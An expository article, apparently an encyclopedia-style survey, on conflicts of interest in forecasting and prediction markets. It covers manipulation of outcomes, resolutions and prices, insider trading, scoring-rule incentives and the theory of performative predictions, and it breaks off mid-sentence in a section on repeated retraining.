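# Conflicts of interest in forecasting: when forecasters resolve or influence the outcome

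## The roles in a forecast and how they come to overlap

A forecasting question asks whether something will happen by a given date, and a forecast gives the probability that it will. People have long put such questions to experts and bookmakers, and public betting on them has grown very quickly in recent years. The Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC) oversees the US exchanges where people bet money on events. Trading on these exchanges passed $25 billion in 2025, according to the CFTC's *Prediction Markets; Public Interest Determinations* (2026), a proposed rule on which bets exchanges may offer. On other sites, anyone can write a question and people bet with play money. News organisations and financial firms use the resulting prices as information about the future.

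A forecast is easiest to trust when one person writes the question, other people bet on it, someone with no stake decides how it turned out, and none of them can cause the event. Often the same person has several of these roles. This overlap creates a conflict of interest when someone who gains if a question comes out one way also has some power over how it comes out.

### One question, four roles

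On Manifold, a betting site that runs on a play currency called mana, people post questions about their own futures, such as "Will I finish my thesis by Friday?" Chen, Zhu and Zheng (2026) give a nearly identical example in *Crowds Believe in You*, for which they collected 6,150 such questions from 1,660 users.

A student who posts the question is its author and picks the wording, the closing date and the starting probability. The wording matters because "finish" could mean a rough draft or a bound copy on the supervisor's desk. Manifold also lets the student bet, which makes the student a forecaster along with everyone else who bets. The student then influences the event by writing the thesis or failing to. On Friday night the student becomes the resolver by announcing the question's resolution, the official decision on the answer that determines which bets win.

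The roles are more separate in a question about next month's inflation figure. An exchange writes the question, traders bet on it, a statistical agency publishes the number that settles it, and millions of shops and customers produce the inflation. But somebody at the agency sees the number early and could bet on it. Similarly, the student is not the only person who can influence the thesis. A supervisor can grant an extension, a flatmate can distract the student by throwing a party, and both can bet. Overlap is a matter of degree, and the thesis question is useful mainly because it is an extreme case.

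### How a market arrives at a probability

A prediction market trades contracts that pay according to how a question resolves. In the simplest design, a YES share pays 1 if the answer is yes and nothing if it is no, and a NO share does the reverse. Suppose YES shares in the thesis market cost 0.60. A trader who puts the chance at 70% expects to gain 0.10 on each share and buys. Buying pushes the price up, and the trader has no reason to buy more once it reaches 0.70. Another trader who puts the chance at 50% buys NO shares and pushes the price back down. The price settles where nobody wants to trade further, and people read it as a probability that gives more weight to those who staked more. On Manifold, a program called an automated market maker quotes the price and takes the other side of each bet. On the exchanges that the CFTC regulates, buyers' and sellers' offers set the price.

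A prediction market contract pays according to the market's resolution, which is supposed to match the event but may not. *market details*, a page of Manifold's documentation, describes a YES share as worth one unit of play money "if the event happens", and also makes each market's creator responsible for resolving it. If the creator is honest and careful, the share pays as described. If the creator holds shares, a trader has to forecast both the event and how the creator will resolve the market.

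### Why honest reporting pays

An older way to reward forecasters needs no trading. Each person states a probability, and a formula scores it once the outcome is known. The best-known formula, the Brier score, is the squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome (1 if the event happened, 0 if it did not), averaged over all the questions a person answered. Lower scores are better.

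Suppose the true chance that the student finishes is 70%. A forecaster who reports *r* pays a penalty of (1 − *r*)² if the thesis gets done, which happens 70% of the time, and *r*² otherwise. The expected penalty is

0.7 × (1 − *r*)² + 0.3 × *r*²

which simplifies to 0.21 + (*r* − 0.7)². No report can remove the 0.21; it comes from the uncertainty of the event. The rest is zero when *r* is 0.7 and grows with every step away from it, in either direction.

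| Report | Penalty if the thesis is finished | Penalty if it is not | Expected penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| 0.7 | 0.09 | 0.49 | 0.21 |
| 0.9 | 0.01 | 0.81 | 0.25 |
| 1.0 | 0.00 | 1.00 | 0.30 |

A formula with this property, that honest reporting gives the best expected score, is called a proper scoring rule. It is strictly proper if every other report has a worse expected score. Using the plain difference between report and outcome as the penalty, without the square, may look sensible but is not proper. The expected penalty would be 0.7 − 0.4*r*, so the forecaster would do best by claiming certainty. Some prediction markets are also based on proper scoring rules, using a market scoring rule to pay each trader for how much they improved on the previous forecast.

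All of this assumes that the 70% is a fixed fact about the world. *Conditional Forecasts and Proper Scoring Rules for Reliable and Accurate Performative Predictions* (Boeken, Zoeter and Mooij, 2025) points out that most work on scoring rules makes this assumption, and traces an explicit statement of it to a 1956 paper by McCarthy, who assumed that neither the forecaster nor the person asking for the forecast "can influence the predicted event". Without that assumption, the algebra no longer holds. If the student is the forecaster, a report of 0.7 still has an average penalty of 0.21, but the student can avoid any penalty by reporting 1 and finishing the thesis or, with less work, by reporting 0 and not finishing it. A forecast can also affect the event through other people, even if the forecaster doesn't intend it to. For example, a supervisor who sees a forecast of 30% may step in and help.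 A forecast that changes what it predicts is called a performative prediction.

Scoring rules also depend on the resolver. In *Forecast Verification and the Uncertain Truth*, Renooij notes that existing scores, including the Brier score, assume that someone can observe the outcome with certainty. Renooij was concerned with honest doubt about what had happened, but the formula can't detect a dishonest answer either, because it compares the forecast with whatever 0 or 1 the resolver supplies.

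### Changing the event, the record or the price

Someone who forecasts or bets on an event and can also influence it may be able to manipulate the outcome, which means changing the event itself to profit from the forecast or bet. With the thesis market at 70%, a NO share costs 0.30 and pays 1 if the market resolves NO, so a student who cares more about mana than about graduating can buy NO and stop writing. The flatmate can also profit by buying NO and hiding the student's laptop charger.

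Resolution manipulation changes the recorded answer without changing the outcome being forecast. For example, a student who holds YES shares in a market on whether they will finish their thesis might hand in an incomplete draft and declare it finished. If an outside source such as a website or sensor decides the answer, a trader can tamper with that source.

Manipulating an outcome is sometimes hard to distinguish from corrupting the record of it. *Settlement Manipulation in Prediction Markets* (2026) examines very short bets on an asset's price, in which a trader who holds the contract buys or sells the asset just before settlement, which moves the price that decides the payout. Under the contract's wording this is outcome manipulation, because the price really did move and nobody falsified a record. But anyone who read the contract as a forecast of what the asset was worth would feel, with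 some justification, that the record had been corrupted, so the classification depends on whether the question is about the asset's price at settlement or its worth.

A trader who manipulates the price is trying to change the displayed probability, not the event or the answer. The trader usually expects to lose money on the bet but wants the probability to move for some other purpose. A parent might buy YES to cheer the student up. When more is at stake, someone might move a prediction market to influence another market. In *Prediction Markets* (2026), a request for public comment, the CFTC invites evidence on this possibility. Other traders can profit by betting against such a move, and *How manipulable are prediction markets?* (2025) combines a large field experiment with a model in which these traders reverse part of the move.

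Trading on inside information differs from all of these, although the four often appear together in complaints. The insider knows the answer, or something close to it, and does not change it. A friend who has seen the finished last chapter on Thursday and buys YES is an insider. *Information Leakage at Population Scale* (2026) cites an action that the CFTC brought in April 2026 against a US Army service member over trades made on classified intelligence. The trades were in a contract about Nicolás Maduro of Venezuela on Polymarket, a cryptocurrency-based prediction market. Insider trading may be unfair to whoever took the other side, and it may be illegal, but it pulls the price toward the truth. In its request for comment, the CFTC asks one question about whether informed traders make prices more reliable and a separate one about events that a single person or small group controls.

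These roles are hard to tell apart from the outside. In a market on whether a thesis will be finished, the trading record looks the same whether the person who bought YES and won knew the thesis was finished, made sure it was, or planned to declare it finished regardless.

### Why anyone would want the overlap

People who can influence an event often have knowledge that would improve a forecast of it. Chakraborty and Das (2014), in *On Manipulation in Prediction Markets When Participants Influence Outcomes Directly*, observe that traders are usually assumed to have no direct control over the outcome, even if some know more than others, and that this assumption often fails in areas where prediction markets have done well, such as elections, sport and software release dates. Their example is a congressional staffer, who knows more than the public about how a vote will go and can also affect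 it. Both the knowledge and the influence come with the job, so a simple ban on betting by people with influence would also exclude what they know.

Useful knowledge also seems to be held by few people. *Information Leakage at Population Scale* summarises an analysis of Polymarket's full trading history that attributed most of the movement of prices toward the truth to about 3% of 1.72 million accounts. The same analysis flagged 1,950 accounts as possible traders on non-public information. That is a small group, and a flag does not prove that an account traded on such information. But prices can become less accurate when insiders leave, even if most of the informed minority are not insiders.

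The dependence is plainer for questions about oneself. Chen and colleagues measured whose orders moved prices toward the eventual answer on Manifold. The market's author accounted for 38% of that movement in markets about the author's own future, compared with 9% in markets about outside events. Banning authors from trading would have removed, or at least delayed, a large part of the information in the markets about themselves. But the author's contribution may not all have been knowledge. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that the author's advantage could also come from controlling the behaviour or resolving the market.

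Conflicts can also arise in the resolver's role, because some questions can be resolved only by the person they are about. A university registry could confirm that a thesis arrived on Friday, but only the student can say whether they enjoyed writing it. A site that wants questions of the second kind has to accept such resolvers. Manifold's *Guidance for running a market* accepts them but leaves most of these markets unranked. By contrast, one of the definitions in the US Commodity Exchange Act, which the CFTC administers, includes an occurrence "beyond the control of the parties to the relevant contract". This legal category is close to McCarthy's assumption. The CFTC still had to ask in 2026 what to do about events under one person's control, which suggests that the category is hard to police.

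### What makes a forecast reliable

A reliable forecast has several qualities, and a conflict of interest can damage one of them without affecting the others.

Calibration is agreement between stated probabilities and how often the events happen. About 70% of the questions given a 70% probability should resolve YES. Calibration is a property of many forecasts together, so a single outcome cannot show whether 70% was right. It is also surprisingly easy to achieve. Of the questions that Chen and colleagues collected about people's own futures, 45% resolved YES, so a forecaster who answered 45% to every one would have been perfectly calibrated without helping anyone tell which events were more likely.

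That forecaster lacks discrimination, the ability to separate events that happen from events that do not. The Brier score reflects both calibration and discrimination. It equals miscalibration, minus discrimination, plus a term for how uncertain the events were to begin with. (Statisticians usually call the discrimination term "resolution", which is unrelated to the resolution of a question.) For final prices in markets about the author, Chen and colleagues report 0.004 − 0.146 + 0.247, which gives a Brier score of 0.105. For markets about outside events, written by people who never asked about themselves, the sum is 0.001 − 0.195 + 0.243, or 0.049. The prices about people were somewhat miscalibrated, but most of the difference between the scores arises because those prices separated people who finished from those who did not less well.

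A market can be well calibrated and discriminate well without measuring the question asked. Suppose every student on the site declares their thesis finished after eleven pages, and traders learn to expect it. Prices will rise to match and will forecast the students' declarations well. But they will badly mislead a reader who wanted to know about theses, and no score computed from the site's own records will reveal this, because those records contain only the declarations. The figures above have the same limit, because Chen and colleagues counted a goal as met when the market resolved YES, and the person who resolved it was normally the person with the goal. Their research assistants compared a sample of the data with the live site and found that the resolutions matched, which rules out copying errors but not people judging their own goals too generously.

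Manipulating the outcome can improve a forecast's accuracy score without any misreporting of what happened. In a market on whether a student will finish a thesis, the student could buy YES until the price reaches 99% and then work through three nights to finish, or push the price down to 1% and give up. Either way, the final price is accurate, but it gives very little information about how likely the student was to finish before betting on the result.

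## The theory of betting on an outcome one can change

Suppose a trader holds *N* YES shares, each paying 1 if an event happens. The event has probability *p*₀ if the trader leaves it alone, and the trader can raise this to *p*₁ at a cost of *c* in money, effort or risk. If the shares cost *a* each, the trader expects a profit of *N*(*p*₀ − *a*) without interfering and *N*(*p*₁ − *a*) − *c* with interfering. The price paid appears in both and cancels out, so interfering pays when

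*N*(*p*₁ − *p*₀) > *c*

Because the price cancels out, someone who bought shares in good faith a month ago has the same temptation as someone who bought them as part of a plan. If a flatmate holds 100 NO shares in the thesis market and can cut the student's chance of finishing from 70% to 40% by hiding a laptop charger, hiding it is worth an expected 30 mana. With ten shares it is worth 3 mana, which is probably too little to justify the argument it would cause.

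### Position size and the cost of interfering

*Manipulation, Informed Trading, and Regulation in Leveraged Event-Linked Markets* (Nechepurenko, 2026) divides the cost of changing an outcome one has bet on into three parts: the action itself, the expected penalty for getting caught, and the cost of trading, since large orders push the price against the buyer. A bribe may cost the same however much the briber has bet, so borrowing money to bet more can make a losing scheme profitable. Suppose a trader can afford 1,000 shares that each pay 1 if the event happens, and a bribe of 500 would raise its probability by 10 percentage points. The bribe would add only 100 to the expected value of those shares, but it becomes profitable if the trader borrows enough to hold more than 5,000.

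The conclusion reverses if detection risk or trading costs grow quickly enough with the size of the bet. Beyond some size, extra shares then make interference less attractive, and a limit on positions can keep traders out of the range where interference is profitable. Nechepurenko does not estimate any of these costs for real events, so the model cannot be used to set the limit for a particular market.

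A limit can also account for what a person already stands to gain or lose outside the market. Robin Hanson, the economist who introduced market scoring rules, gives an example in his chapter of *Information Markets* (Hahn and Tetlock, 2006). An employee would gain $200 worth of professional reputation if a project finished on time. The company thinks a $100 interest in success is enough to prevent sabotage, so it can safely let the employee buy a contract that pays $100 if the project is late. Employees who start with no such interest would need a bonus for success, which they could then trade down to zero but no further. Hanson warns that people could get around the limits by using several accounts or by sharing interests with a friend.

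Hanson also argued that sabotage for trading profit would be rare, because a saboteur needs capital, a financier needs saboteurs, and neither can advertise. *Information Markets* appeared when prediction markets were tiny, but by April 2026 the combined monthly volume on Polymarket and Kalshi, a US exchange, was about $24 billion, according to *Settlement Manipulation in Prediction Markets*. Total volume is only a rough measure of the risk, since the profit from sabotage depends on the stakes in a single market and on how much it costs to change that event. According to *Market Sabotage is Rare*, a post on the blog Overcoming Bias, when little money is at stake the risk is substantial only for events that are much easier to influence than a company's share price. Many questions on sites like Manifold are about such events.

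### Market scoring rules and the profit on long shots

So far *N* has been a given number, but a trader who plans to interfere can choose it. How many shares the trader can buy, and at what price, depends on the market's design. The most convenient design to analyse is the logarithmic market scoring rule, which many automated market makers use. It gives a forecast of *r* a score of *b* × ln(*r*) if the answer is YES and *b* × ln(1 − *r*) if it is NO, where ln is the natural logarithm. Each trader receives the score of the price they leave behind minus the score of the price they found. Moving the price from *p* to *r* therefore earns *b* × ln(*r*/*p*) if the answer is YES. A trader who can force a YES should push the price as close to 1 as possible, for a profit of almost

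*b* × ln(1/*p*)

The number *b* is the market's liquidity. As Freeman, Lahaie and Pennock (2016), in *Crowdsourced Outcome Determination in Prediction Markets*, explain, a larger *b* means that the price moves less for a given sum of money and that the market's operator can lose more. The profit from forcing a YES is 0.69*b* from a price of 0.50 but 3.0*b* from a price of 0.05. In practice the trader buys shares from the market maker, and the profit comes to the same amount. These are the figures for a market with *b* = 100, in which the trader buys until the price reaches 0.99:

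| Starting price | Shares bought | Cost of the shares | Profit if the trader forces YES |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 459.5 | 391.2 | 68.3 |
| 0.20 | 598.1 | 438.2 | 159.9 |
| 0.05 | 754.0 | 455.4 | 298.6 |

Unlikely events are thus the most profitable to bring about, although they are often unlikely because they are hard to bring about, and the extra profit may not cover the extra cost. But the same formula applies to NO shares. If a product launch has a 95% chance of being on time, anyone who can delay it can earn nearly 3.0*b* by buying NO. Delaying a launch is usually much easier than rescuing one that has a 5% chance of being on time.

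Part of this profit comes from other traders. Suppose the market opened at 0.50 and honest traders pushed it down to 0.05. If someone then forces a YES, the operator loses 0.69*b* and the honest traders lose the other 2.3*b*, even though they may have judged the evidence well.

Raising the liquidity parameter *b* makes the displayed price more expensive to distort, but it also raises the reward for changing the outcome in the same proportion. Freeman and colleagues analyse markets in which voters who may hold bets decide the answer. They have to assume a cap on what each voter can spend, because otherwise the incentive to manipulate could be arbitrarily large. Their markets also charge a trading fee, partly to keep prices away from 0 and 1, so that nobody can buy almost-free shares in bulk.

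### Two traders who also decide the outcome

A trader with full control is an extreme case. More often several people have some control, and each has to guess what the others will do. Chakraborty and Das, in *Trading On A Rigged Game*, analyse the smallest version, a game between two players called Alice and Bob:

1. Alice and Bob each receive a private signal, 0 or 1, about whatever they will be voting on.
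2. Alice trades first and moves the market price from 0.50 to a level she chooses.
3. Bob may then move the price again, but there is a known probability that he never trades.
4. Both vote 0 or 1 at the same time, and each share pays the average vote, which is 0, 0.5 or 1.

Alice votes for whatever earns her more. Bob does the same if he has traded; otherwise he votes honestly, according to his signal. A vote can stand for any contribution to an outcome, such as whether an engineer finishes their part of a product launch on time.

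The solution starts from the vote and works backwards. If Alice raised the price, she has bet on a high average, and voting 1 earns her more than voting 0 whatever Bob does. Bob can therefore work out her vote from the price. He can agree with her by voting 1, which makes the shares pay 1, and push the price up to 1. Or he can disagree by voting 0, which makes them pay 0.5, and push the price back to 0.5. Under the logarithmic rule, if Alice left the price at 0.60, agreeing earns Bob 0.51*b* and disagreeing only 0.02*b*. If she left it at 0.90, agreeing earns him 0.11*b* and disagreeing 0.51*b*. The two options earn him the same amount at a threshold of 0.80. If Alice lowered the price instead, the same reasoning applies in reverse, with a threshold of 0.20.

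Other scoring rules have slightly different thresholds, including the quadratic rule, which is the Brier score turned into a market, and the spherical rule, another proper scoring rule:

| Scoring rule | Lower threshold | Upper threshold | Alice's share of the joint profit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logarithmic | 0.2 | 0.8 | 67.81% |
| Quadratic | 0.25 | 0.75 | 75% |
| Spherical | 0.2725 | 0.7275 | 78.32% |

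If Alice is confident that Bob will trade, her best move is to push the price exactly to a threshold. Under the logarithmic rule she might stop at 0.80, the highest price at which Bob will still go along with her. Bob then pushes the price to 1 and both vote 1. Together they win the most that the market maker can lose from a starting price of 0.50, without having to communicate.

The final price equals the payout, but it reveals almost none of what the players knew. Bob's signal affects neither his trade nor his vote. Alice's price is one of two predetermined numbers, and her choice between them shows only which signal she thought Bob was more likely to have.

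This arrangement is risky for Alice if Bob may not trade. Suppose she has moved the price to 0.80, Bob does not trade, and his honest vote is 0. The shares pay 0.5 and she loses 0.22*b*. If Bob is likely enough not to trade, Alice does better by forecasting his honest vote, and the price she chooses equals the average vote she expects. An observer can then work out her private signal from the price, provided that her signal is informative about Bob's.

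However, Bob has to be very likely to stay away. In Chakraborty and Das's example for the quadratic rule, Alice thinks there is a 75% chance that Bob's signal is 1, and she switches to an informative price only if the probability that he stays away exceeds about 95%. In the cases they plot, the switching point is never much below 80%. A little doubt about whether Bob will trade is therefore not enough to protect the market, which needs people who influence the outcome and almost certainly have no bet on it.

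The model fits a committee better than a national election, where one voter has little effect. If honest voters who do not trade are added, Bob can no longer be sure of the result, so his signal matters again and his trade reveals it even when Alice's price is uninformative. Chakraborty and Das also leave out any penalty for a dishonest vote and any interest in the outcome itself, both of which would discourage collusion in many workplaces.

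### Employees betting on their own project

Alice and Bob end up on the same side, but in a firm some employees are likely to bet on success and others on failure. *Outcome Manipulation in Corporate Prediction Markets* (Ottaviani and Sørensen, 2007) models a market on whether a project will meet its deadline. The traders are employees who start with different opinions, have some private information, and dislike risk. Each can work to raise or lower the project's chances, and each additional bit of effort is harder than the last.

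Each employee who bets works toward the outcome they bet on, whether success or failure, so much of their effort cancels out. The employees still have to do this work, but the firm gets little or nothing in return.

The efforts usually do not cancel completely. Ottaviani and Sørensen measure effort by its effect on the logarithm of the odds, and the same shift in log-odds changes a probability near 50% more than one near 0% or 100%. For example, a shift of 0.5 moves a 50% chance to 62% but a 5% chance only to 8%. If two traders are equally cautious, the one whose belief is closer to 50% therefore has more reason to make an effort. When the market price is below 0.50, this is the optimist, and the project becomes more likely to succeed than it would have been without the market. When the price is above 0.50, the pessimist works harder, so a manager who sets up the market to learn about a project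 that is going well slightly reduces its chance of success.

The main result about prices is more reassuring. In equilibrium, the price combines all the traders' private information and correctly includes the effect of their interference. But this depends on a particular form of risk aversion, in which the amount a trader is willing to bet does not depend on their wealth. Ottaviani and Sørensen expect the price to be a biased estimate of the outcome's probability under other forms. They also assume that traders ignore their own effect on the price. They admit this is perhaps unrealistic, and it would be a poor assumption for a market of a dozen colleagues.

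### Rewarding forecasts without rewarding harm

A firm might try to avoid the problem by changing how it pays its forecasters. *Prediction mechanisms that do not incentivize undesirable actions* (Shi, Conitzer and Guo, 2009) identifies all the proper scoring rules under which nobody can earn more by making things worse for the principal, the person or organisation that wants the forecast.

For example, suppose a firm pays each forecaster 1 minus the Brier penalty for a forecast of whether a product will be released successfully. Someone who reported 20% receives 0.36 if the release succeeds and 0.96 if it fails, so they would gain 0.60 by sabotaging a release that would have succeeded. If the firm adds a bonus of 1 for everyone when the release succeeds, the same person receives 1.36 for success and 0.96 for failure. The bonus does not depend on the forecast, so an honest report is still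 best, and it is large enough that no forecaster can gain from sabotage, whatever they reported.

The drawback is that the expense grows with the number of people who could sabotage the release, since each of them needs a bonus. By contrast, the operator's maximum loss under a market scoring rule does not grow with the number of traders. Shi and colleagues prove more generally that, in the worst case, a scheme that never rewards harm costs the principal more by a factor proportional to the number of forecasters. They find a similar cost when the principal's interests are uncertain or forecasters can take only certain actions.

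The principal also has to prefer one outcome. A firm usually wants its product released, but a public forecasting site has no preferred winner in a football match, so it has no obvious outcome to attach the bonus to.

### Forecasting one's own effort

The conflict is hardest to avoid when the forecast is about the forecaster's own work. *Predicting Your Own Effort* (Bacon, Chen and colleagues, 2012) considers a worker and a manager who both know something about how long a task will take. The worker tells the manager what they know, the manager forecasts the completion time, and the worker then does the task. The worker can go slowly or pretend that a finished task is unfinished, but cannot finish faster than their best effort allows or pass off unfinished work as complete.

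Rewarding accuracy alone gives the worker a reason to waste time. If the forecast was six days and the work is ready after four, the worker scores better by waiting two days to hand it in. Bacon and colleagues want a scoring system that avoids this and meets four conditions: the worker shares information honestly, the manager reports the expected time, the worker makes their best effort, and the pair cannot gain by colluding.

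They prove exactly which systems meet all four. Both people's scores have to follow a proper scoring rule for an expected value, and both the worker's score and the pair's total must never rise when the task takes longer. If no task takes more than ten days, one such score, given to both people, is

2*tf* − *f*² − 21*t*

where *f* is the forecast and *t* the actual time in days. The first two terms are best on average when *f* equals the expected time. The last term makes delay so expensive that it always outweighs the gain from matching the forecast. With a forecast of six days, handing the work in after four scores −72 and waiting until day six scores −90.

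All the scores in this example are negative, so a worker who loses points on every task may prefer to do fewer of them. Bacon and colleagues suggest a large bonus for each completed task, which requires the company to tell a whole task from a part of one. If scores are never negative, workers gain by splitting a job into unrelated pieces and collecting a score for each, although the extra forecasts are no more accurate. Updated forecasts create another problem, which Bacon and colleagues leave unsolved. If the score is an average over all forecasts, the pair can submit many just before the task is finished, when they know the answer.

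The solution works because the worker can influence the time in only one direction and the company wants the opposite. It also assumes that best effort is no extra burden for the worker, or that ordinary pay and promotion already make it worthwhile. The case of a student deciding whether to write a thesis at all differs because the effort is the main burden.

### Whether traders can price manipulation in

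A common reply is that traders who expect someone to interfere will adjust their bets, so the price will still be right. This argument is fairly convincing for price manipulation. In his chapter in Hahn and Tetlock, Hanson treats someone who trades to distort the price as one more source of random orders. The prospect of profiting from these orders gives other traders a reason to research the event, which can make the price more accurate on average.

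That mechanism depends on the manipulator being unable to change the outcome. A trader who bets against a distorted price normally wins when the outcome is known, but may lose if the manipulator controls the event and can make the wrong forecast come true. Traders then profit from researching the manipulator rather than the event. Someone who knows a great deal about the project may have little reason to trade on that information if a colleague can change the outcome.

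Suppose traders research the manipulator and correctly estimate a 30% chance that someone will force an event that has a 10% chance of happening by itself. The correct price is 0.10 + 0.30 × 0.90, or 0.37, and prices set this way will be well calibrated. But a reader who wants to know how likely the event was without interference cannot work out the 10% from the price alone, because an event with a natural chance of 37% and no manipulator would have the same price.

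Pricing in the manipulation discourages it somewhat. Under the logarithmic rule, forcing a YES outcome earns about 1.0*b* when the price starts at 0.37, compared with 2.3*b* when it starts at 0.10. But the higher price also lets the suspected manipulator profit by buying NO and leaving the event alone. Traders therefore have to predict both whether the manipulator will act and which way they will bet.

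Whether manipulation matters depends on what the price is used for. A caterer deciding whether to order food for a launch party needs only the probability that the launch will happen, including any effect of manipulation. An executive deciding whether to move engineers onto the project needs to know the project's condition. In Ottaviani and Sørensen's market, the price mixes that information with the effects of people's bets. In Alice and Bob's collusive equilibrium, the price is perfectly accurate but gives the executive almost no useful information.

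Honest traders can also lose money to manipulation that everyone anticipates. *Settlement Manipulation in Prediction Markets*, which also reports signs of manipulation in real markets, models this for short-term bets on an asset's price. Everyone in the model knows that a buyer of the contract may try to push the asset's price up just before the close. After someone buys the contract, dealers in the asset treat a late purchase of the asset as a possible push and raise their price less in response. This makes the closing price less informative about the asset's value and puts whoever bought the contract at a disadvantage. A manipulator can make up for this by pushing harder. An ordinary buyer pays the same amount for the contract but collects less on average, and the difference goes to the manipulator and to the dealer who sold the contract.

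## The theory of forecasts that change what they predict

A forecast can change the event it predicts even when nobody has bet on the outcome or means to interfere. If a traffic service predicts that a road will be clear, drivers switch to it and the road fills up. If a video site predicts that a visitor will like a video and displays it prominently, the visitor becomes more likely to watch it. Both examples come from *Performative Prediction* (Hardt and Mendler-Dünner, 2023), a review of research on such effects that traces the problem back to the 1920s.

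### Morgenstern's objection and the reply to it

In 1928 the economist Oskar Morgenstern, later one of the founders of game theory, argued that economic forecasting was impossible with economic theory and statistics alone. He reasoned that a forecast published with enough authority would lead people to act differently, their actions would change the economy, and the forecast would no longer apply. Morgenstern thought this problem affected all predictions about society and set them apart from predictions about nature.

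In *The Predictability of Social Events* (1954), Grunberg and Modigliani distinguished private predictions, which cannot affect events, from public ones, which can, and asked when a public prediction about prices would still come true. Herbert Simon, also in 1954, studied election forecasts, which may draw voters toward the leading candidate or toward the underdog. All three concluded that a correct public forecast can exist as long as the outcome depends continuously on the forecast, so that a tiny change in the forecast never causes a sudden jump in the outcome.

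The argument is short. Let *f*(*p*) be the event's probability after a forecaster publishes *p*. If the forecaster publishes 0, the probability must be at or above the forecast, because it cannot be negative. If the forecaster publishes 1, the probability must be at or below the forecast. Since *f* has no jumps, it cannot get from one side to the other without equalling the forecast somewhere. At that point

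*p* = *f*(*p*)

and the forecast is correct even after everyone has reacted to it. Such a number is a fixed-point forecast.

Suppose the thesis student's supervisor helps more when the published probability is low, so that *f*(*p*) = 0.9 − 0.5*p*. A forecast of 30% is self-defeating because the supervisor helps more and the chance rises to 75%. A forecast of 90% is also self-defeating, because the supervisor helps less and the chance falls to 45%. But a forecast of 60% is accurate, because the resulting chance is also 60%.

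Other forecasts push events toward themselves, and then several different forecasts can be correct. Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues (2023), in *Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules*, imagine a newspaper whose AI forecasts whether a bank will suffer a run. Depositors read the forecast before deciding whether to withdraw their money, and the probability of a run becomes

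*f*(*p*) = *p* − 1.5(*p* − 0.1)(*p* − 0.6)(*p* − 0.9)

If the newspaper publishes a forecast of 10%, 60% or 90%, the probability of a run will match it. The newspaper therefore chooses the probability when it chooses which of these forecasts to publish. The 60% forecast is also unstable. If the newspaper publishes 65%, the probability rises to about 66%, and if it keeps updating its forecast to match, both move toward 90%. If it starts at 55%, the same updating moves them toward 10%.

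Continuity can fail because people often act on thresholds. In an example from Boeken and colleagues, a government imposes social distancing only if a forecast puts the chance of many Covid-19 infections above 50%. The example assumes that distancing always prevents an outbreak and that an outbreak always happens without it. Every forecast above 50% is then wrong because no outbreak follows, and every forecast of 50% or less is wrong because one does.

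The forecaster can avoid this problem by giving a separate forecast for each policy, saying that an outbreak is certain without distancing and impossible with it. Publishing them changes which policy the government picks, but not what happens under either policy. Climate scientists do something similar when they forecast temperatures under several pollution scenarios.

Economists also found limits to the 1954 result. Jordan (1980), in *On the predictability of economic events*, modelled an economy under uncertainty and showed that a statistically correct public prediction may not exist unless it is based on a very narrow class of data. But Grunberg (1986), in *Predictability and Reflexivity*, maintained that in most cases of self-defeating prediction at least one correct prediction exists in principle. Morgenstern's objection, too, is probably best read as describing a real difficulty rather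 than an impossibility.

### Why an honest forecast can get the worst score

A forecaster who publishes a fixed point is honest in the sense that they still believe the number after publishing it. But scoring rules that reward honesty about events the forecast can't influence may penalise this honesty when the forecast can influence the outcome.

Suppose people back a crowdfunding campaign more readily when it looks likely to succeed, so that *f*(*p*) = 0.2 + 0.6*p*. The only fixed point is 0.5. The expected Brier score is

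(*p* − *f*(*p*))² + *f*(*p*)(1 − *f*(*p*))

The first term is the squared error of the forecast, and the second is the remaining uncertainty of the event. The second term was 0.21 when the chance of finishing the thesis was fixed at 70%, but here it depends on the published forecast.

| Published forecast | Chance of success after publication | Squared error | Remaining uncertainty | Expected Brier score |
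|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.20 | 0.04 | 0.16 | 0.20 |
| 0.25 | 0.35 | 0.01 | 0.2275 | 0.2375 |
| 0.5 | 0.50 | 0 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| 0.75 | 0.65 | 0.01 | 0.2275 | 0.2375 |
| 1 | 0.80 | 0.04 | 0.16 | 0.20 |

The honest forecast gets the worst expected score. A forecaster who publishes 0 or 1 is wrong by 20 percentage points but still gets a better expected score, because publishing that forecast makes the campaign's outcome easier to predict. The score gives the forecaster no reason to prefer making the campaign succeed to making it fail.

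The problem is worse in the bank run example. The expected Brier score is 0.09 at the fixed points of 10% and 90%. If the newspaper publishes 100%, the chance of a run becomes 94.6% and the expected score falls to 0.054, the lowest possible. A forecaster who cared only about the score would therefore publish 100%.

When the forecast has less influence, the distortion is smaller but rarely disappears. With *f*(*p*) = 0.56 + 0.2*p*, the fixed point is 70%, but the best report is about 77%, which makes the true probability about 71%. For yes-or-no questions under the Brier score, Oesterheld and colleagues' results imply that the best report differs from the true probability by at most the steepest slope of *f* times the report's distance from 50%. Here that limit is about 0.2 × 0.27, or 5 percentage points, and the best report's error equals it.

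Replacing the Brier score with another proper scoring rule does not solve the problem. Oesterheld and colleagues prove that every strictly proper rule fails for some *f*, even when *f* has a single fixed point and dampens the forecast's influence. They also show that if *f* is drawn at random from a broad class of smooth functions, an optimal report strictly between 0 and 1 is almost never a fixed point.

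### Retraining until the forecast comes true

So far the forecaster has known *f*. In practice a forecaster may not know it, and may have to publish a forecast, see what happens and adjust. *Performative Prediction* (Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues, 2020) developed a theory of this process for machine learning, which usually treats the data as independent of a model's predictions. In the paper's standard example, a bank charges more interest to customers its lending model rates as risky, which makes it harder for them to repay.

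The theory starts with a distribution map, *D*(*θ*), which gives the distribution of data that appears once the bank uses a model with settings *θ*. The model's performative risk is its average loss on those data:

PR(*θ*) = average of *ℓ*(*z*; *θ*), for data *z* drawn from *D*(*θ*)

The loss *ℓ* measures how badly the model predicts each case. The settings *θ* appear twice because they both produce the predictions and affect the data.

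A model is performatively stable if, on the data it produces, no other model would do better. It is performatively optimal if it has the lowest performative risk when each model is judged on the data it would itself produce. In the crowdfunding example, the model's only setting is the published forecast *p*, and performative risk is the expected Brier score. The stable forecast is 0.5, and the optimal ones are 0 and 1.

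Repeated retraining means fitting the best model to the current data, using it, collecting the new data and fitting again. Perdomo and colleagues prove that this process converges to a single stable model if

*ε* < *γ*/*β*

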